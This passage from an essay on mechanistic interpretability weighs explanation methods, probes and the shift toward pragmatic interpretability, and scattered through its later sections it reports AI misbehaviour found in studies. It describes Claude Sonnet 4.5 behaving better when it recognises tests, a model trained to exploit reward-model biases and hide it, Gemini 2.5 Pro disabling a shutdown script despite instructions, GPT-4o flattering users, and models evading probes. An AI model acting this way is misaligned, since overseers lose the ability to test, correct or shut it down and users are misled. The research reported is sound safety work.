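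Standardising one choice would not eliminate the disagreement. The measure of success had the most influence, and fixing it reduced the overall disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%. The study covers one model and one task, and its mix of analyses is uneven. About half of the analyses that produced a circuit used the same measure of success, because the other measures usually led to no circuit.

### When different circuits do the same work

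One reply is that different circuits may be interchangeable samples of the same mechanism. The best evidence for this is in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They kept the task and search method fixed but varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three draws per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

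The circuits looked very different. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet in all five models, a circuit from one draw did almost exactly as well on another draw's prompts as on its own. Connections found in only one band helped almost as much on other bands as on their own. Adding them to the connections common to every band raised the largest model's accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others.

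In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The connections common to all five included most of the induction heads, which researchers already knew were responsible for copying. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests showed that these circuits differed in function as well as in their connections.

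The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

Mahale rejects this reply for the GPT-2 circuits because they did not get the same examples right. After correcting for chance, agreement between circuits was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But this figure is hard to interpret. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, so they were poor explanations anyway. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance on 90.5% of examples (0.95² + 0.05²). They actually agreed on 92%. Their low corrected score means only that their rare errors fell on different examples.

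Even if two circuits always gave the same answers, that would not show that they share a mechanism. For example, h₁ and h₂ always agree but use different formulas, as do h₃ and h₄. The circuits' shared core of induction heads is better evidence of a shared mechanism than their matching scores are.

The two studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words, whereas Mahale varied the analysis. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried another search method on their largest model, the circuits it found were right only 2% of the time, compared with 88% for circuits of the same size from the original method. Functional equivalence therefore explains differences between repeated runs of one good method, but not most of the differences between methods.

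### Dictionaries of different sizes

The same question applies to the features that sparse autoencoders find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features are atomic, meaning that none breaks down into simpler ones. They compared dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2 small.

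One test of a dictionary's completeness is to add features from a larger dictionary to it. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had a feature for the same thing, which is now counted twice. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

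To test whether features could be broken into smaller ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the original features may contain something the parts leave out.

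The sparsity penalty helps explain why large dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a layer represents colours and shapes along directions of length one, all at right angles. A blue square activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. A larger dictionary could instead have a "blue square" feature that points halfway between them. This feature would need a value of √2 to rebuild the same activations, so the penalty would be about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, training would favour nine compound features over six simple ones, even if colour and shape were independent.

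Dictionaries can also differ for reasons other than size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". A researcher who finds a feature in one dictionary therefore has reason to check whether it appears in another before treating it as part of the network.

### Maps that do the work themselves

The objection to causal abstraction goes further, because it concerns the test itself. An interchange intervention requires a map between the network's activations and the variables of a proposed procedure. Researchers usually train this map and allow it only to rotate or reflect the activations, because they assume that concepts are directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked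 what happens when any reversible map is allowed.

They prove that any procedure for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- it is possible to list the inputs one by one
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer
- for every possible output, each layer has some set of activations that produces it
- the order of the procedure's steps can match the order of the layers
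- the network gives the right answers

The reason is roughly that the map can act as a look-up table. As long as the network produces a different pattern of activations for each input, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the pattern and return whatever values the procedure would have computed. After a swap, the map can supply activations that lead to the required output.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the task of naming the right person, and a procedure with one intermediate variable that records the order of the names. With complex maps, language models with random weights, which can't do the task, passed every interchange test. On a simpler task, however, one of the three procedures they tested never scored much above 50% with any map. They attribute this to using too small a map.

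Restricting the maps makes the test informative again. In the language model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training was complete, which suggests that training had made the variable easier to read. But a linear map, like a linear probe, misses anything encoded nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Their objection weakens the account of modular addition much less, because Nanda and colleagues found the waves in the network's own weights and did not train a flexible map to produce them.

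### What the explanations have in common

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, accept that evidence is often consistent with an equivalence class of explanations. They recommend that researchers describe the class and claim only what is true of every member. For the block on the spring, researchers would report k/m rather than k. They add that the class depends on what people can do to the system. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, but people can tell them apart with a magnet.

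This works well for the copying circuits, which share a core. It works less well for the four-neuron network, because the pairs h₁, h₂ and h₃, h₄ have no neurons in common, so we can say only that either pair is enough. The part that Mahale's circuits share would be too small for a regulator to learn much from it.

For dictionaries, Joshi and colleagues describe a more specific remedy, training a sparse autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under stated assumptions, this recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. Their approach also helps explain Sutter and colleagues' result. With unrestricted maps, the equivalence class contains every procedure that solves the task, so researchers can't conclude anything about the mechanism until they justify a restriction.

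### Better explanations, or several

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that each network still has one right explanation, its "ur-explanation", which is an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures. The paper's layer-by-layer standard of faithfulness would rule out any account of the four-neuron network that omits two active neurons. But a complete copy of the network would match it perfectly without explaining anything, so researchers still have to decide what to leave out.

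In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi evaluate the field's methods by explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one theory better than another when both fit the evidence. Simplicity is the best-known example. It would eliminate four of the six circuits in the four-neuron network, but the circuit h₁, h₂ would tie with the circuit h₃, h₄. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different one. Simplicity is more useful against the look-up-table maps, which are much more complicated than the procedures they are meant to reveal, but it would not settle how much complexity researchers should accept.

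Williams and colleagues support their doubts about a single correct breakdown by pointing to biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without regarding any of these as the only real level. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a basic step, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, a broad feature may help someone steer a model, while someone tracing an error may need the finer features it splits into. This is a good answer to the results on dictionary size. Leask and colleagues conclude something similar, advising researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

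The view that different purposes call for different descriptions is a weaker answer to the results on circuits. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the level of detail the same, so different purposes can't explain why their explanations conflict. Mahale's analysts also all answered the same question about the same behaviour. Requiring a description to be useful doesn't rule out the look-up-table maps either, because someone with such a map could predict and control the output of an untrained network. People can choose different descriptions for different purposes, but deleting h₁ from the four-neuron network has only one set of effects, and any description that covers those effects must state them correctly.

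## Which kind of description is more useful?

Pragmatists want people to judge descriptions of neural networks by what each one lets a particular person do, just as an engineer may describe a spring by its stiffness for one job and by its natural frequency for another. A company that screens requests to a chatbot needs a reliable alarm and may not care how the network produces the signal. An engineer repairing the chatbot needs to know what to change and what else will change with it. Researchers can then compare rival descriptions of the same network on a task that anyone can score.

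Joshi and colleagues name two papers as precursors of today's pragmatic interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton pointed out that people wanted different things from interpretable models, including grounds for trust, causal knowledge and reliable performance in new conditions. A model can provide one of these without the others. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed ways to test for such benefits. The most direct is to give an explanation to the people who will use it and see whether they do their real work better. Researchers can also use simplified tasks or a formal measure, such as the size of a model, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formal measures were most appropriate once tests on people had supported them.

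### Google DeepMind changes course

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind adopted a version of this view in 2025. Its leader, Neel Nanda, who had earlier led the analysis of the network that adds on a circle, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team say they are disappointed with progress towards complete reverse engineering, both their own and other people's. They now measure their research by *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet, such as detecting deception in a much more capable system. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and develop new ones only when those fail.

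Much of the change came from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which they spent much of 2024 on. They judged progress by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed the activations for a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have meant something, but nobody knew what a smaller error would let people do. The team now thinks proxy tasks would have taught them more in less time.

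Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations corresponding to being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model.

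The 8% is less certain than it looks, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Google DeepMind accept that it is hard to verify whether the model would behave the same way if it did not classify the situation as a test. Subtracting several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it attempt blackmail, so the result depended partly on which direction the researchers subtracted.

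### Detecting harmful requests

The DeepMind team had already tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting when someone is asking a chatbot for something harmful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported comparing two kinds of probe on a layer of Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters. A dense probe uses every number in the layer, while a sparse probe uses only a few features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The team expected sparse probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a handful of meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

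They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. Others put harmful-looking text inside an innocent request, such as one to count the words in the text. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocent requests.

Dense probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a sparse probe fitted the training data and handled similar prompts well, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A dense probe trained on ĥ, the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activations h, which suggests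 that the dictionary had discarded information about harm.

Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single basic concept. A dense probe can combine traces of many concepts into one useful signal. If the probe did this, the dictionary could describe the model's concepts correctly and still be worse at detecting harmful intent.

The sparse probes did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. This made the comparison slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the dense probes might otherwise have learned the formatting and failed on new prompts.

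Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the same idea on many classification datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Averaged over the datasets, plain logistic regression on the activations did better than dictionary features in all four. The researchers also tested whether dictionary features added anything to other methods, but combinations that included them did not consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods alone.

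*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for sparse autoencoders kept disappearing when the researchers looked harder for a strong baseline. Simpler tools could even find accidental patterns in a dataset. This is a reason for caution about earlier successes. Kantamneni and colleagues note that each came from a detailed study of one example, with baselines of varying rigour. However, the two negative studies aren't fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

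### Asking the model instead

Many people hope to use features to control a model as well as to monitor it. The obvious alternative is to ask the model for what they want. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares the two on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. In one half of the benchmark, the model has to follow an instruction, such as giving advice on sleep, while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as rivers. Another language model scores the answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

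3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method that makes the model repeat "river" endlessly scores zero.

In the steering half of the benchmark, prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. In the other half, which tests detecting a concept in text, simple methods did best, including subtracting one group's average activations from another's. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in either half. Smith and colleagues cite the steering results as one reason for moving away from sparse autoencoders.

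Part of the problem may be that a feature's label doesn't always match what increasing the feature does. Prompting also has limits that AxBench doesn't test. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that nobody is testing it might not work, since a tester might say the same thing. Subtracting a direction doesn't rely on the model accepting any such claim.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews steering, and its findings are not much more encouraging. The same intervention can work on one input and fail or cause unintended effects on another. In one case, researchers found a refusal feature by training a sparse autoencoder on chat text, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text.

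When labelled data were scarce, deleting dictionary features worked better than baseline methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Lee and colleagues describe a concept bottleneck for knee X-rays that performed significantly better when medical experts corrected its concept scores. But a list of concepts made for one task doesn't transfer easily to others.

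### Looking for a planted flaw

Monitoring and steering both start with a known concept, but an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. To practise auditing, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask colleagues to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of the automatic system scoring its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what it had been trained to do. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden goal, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

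Google DeepMind counts this among the real successes of sparse autoencoders, which it considers a powerful tool for suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of. The experiment doesn't show how much the successful teams gained from access to the model's internals, because the unsuccessful team also lacked the training data. One failed team is also too few to measure the difference. The successful teams identified the model's objective, which is much less than a causal account of how the model carried it out.

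Ordinary testing has often been enough to deal with flaws that nobody planted. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its answers, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and changed the training and the system prompt. Potts, a co-author of AxBench and a defender of interpretability research, observes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that, as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or traced the problem to particular weights.

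The DeepMind team describe a similar case with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model a series of maths problems and told it they would shut it down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. They had planned to use more elaborate methods only if this failed. Their explanation is empirical because it identifies which wording changes the behaviour but doesn't cover how the network processes either wording.

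### The case against the mechanistic programme

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further than the DeepMind team. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, they argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken assumption and that funders should scale it down. Large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that none of the parts has alone. Weather is also a complex system, and meteorologists study it through fronts and storms rather than by tracing molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study models in the same way, through patterns of activity spread over many neurons.

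They also argue that an advanced model is hard to compress into a description a person can understand. Its weights take up terabytes, and a person can hold about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, something far simpler could probably replace it. A summary could leave out the exceptions, but the dangers are often in those unusual cases.

Some explanations have also held up poorly under further testing. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but on another dataset it responded to different kinds of sentence. DeepMind researchers spent months studying one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the circuit worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the task. In one study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, barely changed when researchers set layers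 of the network to random values.

The essay's evidence is uneven. Saliency maps don't describe the steps of a computation, so their failure is evidence against a neighbouring field rather than mechanistic interpretability. The Chinchilla result is more relevant. The compression argument holds for a complete account of a large model, and it fits the success with modular addition, since one line of arithmetic can replace that network. But it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, such as CLIP classifying an apple by the word on its label. Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe using the alternative they prefer, which is to find and adjust directions in the activations.

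### What a mechanism might add

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks mechanisms matter most when outward behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses. For example, a model could pass the same tests whether it shares its developers' aims or is waiting for a better opportunity to act against them. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's, and thinks a method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if its users know why it works.

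Gao responds to the complaint about progress by comparing older and newer circuits. In 2022, a circuit for naming the right person, the task that Mahale later studied in GPT-2, contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but they come from models that OpenAI trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" with a long way to go. Gao adds that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise.

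A reply posted beneath Gao's article questions whether full understanding is possible. To be sure of any answer about a model, someone would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. This is harder because other parts of a network can take over when a component is disabled. If Gao would accept good but incomplete evidence, it isn't clear how his aim differs from the pragmatists'.

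Potts is more optimistic about understanding large systems. He argues that people built these networks and can inspect every part, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. He also gives cases where partial knowledge of a mechanism helped engineers. The discovery of induction heads, for example, led to better state-space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer. But he concedes that he can't cite a comparable success in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term.

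Incomplete knowledge of a network's internals can still supplement tests of its behavior. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues this, but also argues that neither approach would be reliable against a superintelligent system. Two unreliable checks are most useful together if they fail in different cases. A probe might detect something that the model's answers conceal, even if nobody knows how the model computes it.

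### When a proxy stops tracking its target

The pragmatic view depends on proxy tasks, which could mislead. Google DeepMind give the example of a lie detector that works by detecting when a model writes "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every lie that the model planned more carefully. The team advise researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

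Joshi and colleagues think this advice concedes their point. Success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if no other explanation would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real task. This is the same identifiability question that arose over the mass of the block on the spring. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of data and model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question. On their account, the sparse probes failed on unfamiliar data because the training data did not determine which features should carry over.

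An example from Lee and colleagues shows how a successful test can fit two explanations. A model translating English into Spanish has to choose a masculine or feminine form for "the doctor". In the test sentences, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. An auditor who uses the neuron to detect bias would get the same results under either explanation unless the test also included sentences about women doctors or men in other jobs.

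This objection limits what people can conclude from a proxy, but it doesn't automatically favour mechanistic descriptions. Circuits have the same problem, as the Chinchilla result shows. Smith and colleagues found that dense probes worked on two new jailbreaks by testing the probes, which didn't require a proof of identifiability. It is less certain whether the probes would work on a third, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

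A probe is only a proxy for the fault it detects, so training a model until the probe stops flagging the fault may leave the fault in place and make it harder to detect. Supporters of ambitious interpretability hope that a full account of the mechanism would be harder to evade, but nobody can test this yet because no such account exists for a large model.

### Different tasks, different descriptions

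Joshi and colleagues suggest that tasks differ in how precisely a description has to identify a network's concepts. Suppose a layer encodes sentiment s and topic t, but a researcher's method recovers two mixtures of them:

u = s + t

v = s − t

A probe can still recover sentiment exactly, as (u + v)/2. But if the researcher mistakes u for sentiment and increases it by 1, both s and t rise by a half. Detecting a concept therefore requires less than changing it without changing others.

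Empirical descriptions have worked better for monitoring. Linear probes take little compute, and they beat dictionary features in the comparisons by DeepMind and by Kantamneni and colleagues. A monitor only needs to be accurate, and its users can retest it as new kinds of input appear. More elaborate monitors may produce claims that the evidence doesn't support. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* discusses a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The method's developers warn that the descriptions could include things the activations do not contain.

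So far, prompting and fine-tuning control a model's general behaviour better than changing its internal features does. The successes with internal features involve narrow targets or concepts that experts had already named. These results don't yet support the expectation that mechanistic descriptions should be more useful for editing, which requires separating a concept from related ones.

Behavioural tests have found and explained more real, previously unknown flaws than studies of model internals have. Internal features have helped auditors form hypotheses, and a direction in the activations repaired Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these are empirical uses of the internals. Detailed mechanisms have contributed little so far. The argument for studying them is that a model might deceive its testers, in which case its behaviour would be the least reliable guide.

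In scientific discovery, learned features have provided useful leads, as in chess and nuclear physics, without a circuit-level explanation. Gambhir and colleagues set a higher standard for a discovery. People must be able to check how the model reached its result and connect it with what they already know, or they have only "a contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements". An empirical description of a network can therefore start a discovery about the world, but scientists still need evidence from the domain to complete it. When researchers study the network itself, as with induction heads and modular addition, mechanistic descriptions have shown how the parts produce the answer, which no probe could do.

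## How to test an interpretability claim

Most claims about a model's internals are of three kinds: that a named parameter means what its name suggests, that a learned feature stands for some concept, or that a circuit carries out some behaviour. Researchers tend to check each kind differently. They compare parameters with measurements, score feature labels, and delete parts of circuits. But the claims go wrong for much the same reasons. The claim may be stronger than the evidence supports, something meaningless may pass the same test, the method may be unreliable, or one good score may distract from a bad one. A tester can check any claim for these problems in that order.

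### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Let h be the activations in some layer, and let y be 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it complies.

- *Association*: do the activations predict refusal? They do if p(y | h) differs from p(y), which a probe can establish.
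- *Intervention*: does the model refuse more or less often when someone sets the activations to a chosen value h̃? Researchers compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" marks a value that someone imposed.
- *Counterfactual*: the model complied with one particular harmful request. Would it have refused that request if its activations had been different?

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. h may predict refusal only because an earlier layer influences both, in which case changing h might not affect refusal. If changing h does affect refusal, the finding applies only to that change on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak.

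A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about activations by rerunning a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't give one patient both of two treatments from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. Claims about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, a researcher must know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm, and that is usually the point in dispute.

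The table adapts their comparison of the claims people want to make with the claims common methods support. They place all three desired claims at the counterfactual level.

| Method | Desired claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | A few features at a time can rebuild the activations (association) |
| Automatic label | The feature stands for the concept in the label | The label predicts when the feature is active on new text (association) |
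| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention) |

Claims about built-in parameters can be tested the same way. Suppose an engineer claims that the fitted θ is the stiffness of the spring in an arm. If θ is higher for arms with stiffer springs, that is associational evidence. An intervention would be to replace one arm's spring with another of known stiffness, leave the rest of the arm unchanged, and refit the model. The engineer has to change the actual spring, because changing θ inside the model shows only how θ affects the model's output.

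### Validation is not identification

A successful intervention may not support the claim drawn from it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, criticise what they call validation metric substitution, where researchers report a good score, such as the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces, as if it showed that they had found the cause. The score measures the effect of the intervention. To identify the cause, researchers also need grounds for thinking that other mechanisms would have given a different result.

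For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind a causal conclusion:

- the chosen components include every causal route to the behaviour
- the patch doesn't switch on a route that is normally inactive
- the score measures the property that the researchers care about

One proposal is for interpretability researchers to adopt a practice from economics, where papers that make causal claims state the assumptions behind them. Interpretability researchers would also test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusion would change if that assumption were false.

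Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support, three did so in part, and two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished the two. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so we can't infer from the counts how common the problem is.

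A second audit, of 30 papers, adds little. Two coders again found no section on identification assumptions, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't normally contain one. They agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. Lin and Liu's argument doesn't depend on these numbers. In the four-neuron XOR network, either of two circuits gives every answer correctly, so we can't tell from a perfect score which one the network relies on.

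It helps to write down in advance what would count against a claim. According to Lee and colleagues, a claim usable for debugging needs a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. Such a claim might be that adding a stated amount of a direction will raise refusals on 200 listed prompts from 10% to at least 60% and change at most 2% of answers to harmless requests.

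### Randomising the network

A test is informative only if a false claim would probably fail it. One way to check this is to run the test on a network that has learned nothing. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps in 2018 and found that some maps hardly differed from those of the trained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on the labels of sparse autoencoder features. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they made copies whose random weights had the same mean and spread as the trained ones. They trained autoencoders on every version and had a language model label 100 features from each. To score each label, a judge used it to decide whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated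 the feature.

In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test could give a bad result, since scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each word's input values with new random numbers every time the word appeared.

Random networks may do well because text has structure before any network processes it. A rare word such as "river" always enters the network as the same list of numbers. Random weights transform that list but don't remove all of its structure, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "river" and a judge can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation in small artificial examples, but also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more.

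In the trained networks, though, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random networks tended to respond to only one word or a few at any depth. A high average label score is therefore poor evidence that training produced the features, but that doesn't mean a trained network's features are worthless. The control's results also vary by setting. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random versions of the smaller Pythia models, and they cite a chess study in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

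### Randomising the method

Researchers can also randomise the interpretability tool instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some weights stay at or near their random starting values. One version freezes the direction of every feature, and another freezes the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third lets the directions change but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

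On one layer of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for labelling, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for finding features that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The labelling score alone gives no indication that the restricted autoencoders' features had barely moved from random directions.

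However, the version that matched ordinary autoencoders on labelling let its random directions move a limited distance during training. Two random directions in the layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that moves as far as this version allows could reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real concept. The result therefore shows that the scores don't require much learning, though they may still require some.

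A random control must also match the discovered circuit in size. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, 73.2% of pairs disagreed for the discovered circuits and 67.7% for random sets of connections. At matched sizes, pairs disagreed more often for the random sets. The result reversed because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's components, so it always produces the same statement.

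### A patch that misleads

Interventions on directions need their own controls. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study in which Makelov and colleagues patched what appeared to be the right direction for a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. But activating a second direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change.

A three-neuron network shows how a patch can give the right result for the wrong reason. The network has to return its input, which is either 1 or −1. Neuron h₁ copies the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron h₂ is 0 for both inputs. Neuron h₃ also copies the input, and the output is h₃ + 2h₂.

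Suppose a researcher thinks that the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ carries the input. The values of (h₁, h₂) are (−1, 0) for an input of −1 and (1, 0) for an input of 1. Copying the component along that direction from the second run into the first turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, as the researcher predicted. The reverse swap also works, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

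But the model's answers on ordinary inputs come from h₃ alone. The patch changed the output by pushing h₂ to a value it never takes on ordinary inputs, which activated a pathway that those inputs don't use. A researcher could discover the mistake by deleting h₁ and h₂, which leaves every answer on ordinary inputs unchanged, or by checking whether the patched activations stay within their usual range.

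### Practising on known answers

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested methods from neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a computer chip from the 1970s, while it ran three video games, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some of them stopped one game from starting but not the other two. Each transistor performs a small part of a general operation, such as adding binary digits, but a neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded from these results that some were "Donkey Kong transistors", dedicated to that game.

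The interventions were sound and their effects were real, but the description would have been wrong. Testing more games would have helped to reveal this. Someone who deletes an attention head and finds that only one of three behaviours gets worse could easily make the same mistake.

Researchers can also test interpretability methods on neural networks built to work in a known way. A program called Tracr turns a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know every step the network performs. Such networks are much tidier than trained ones, so success on them is only a minimum requirement for a method.

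Another option is to make artificial activations from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does this with 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each example is a sum of about 20 of these directions, in varying amounts. The data therefore satisfy the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. The researchers tested four autoencoder designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero, and gave each one the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

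| Design | Features found when all are equally common | Features found when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

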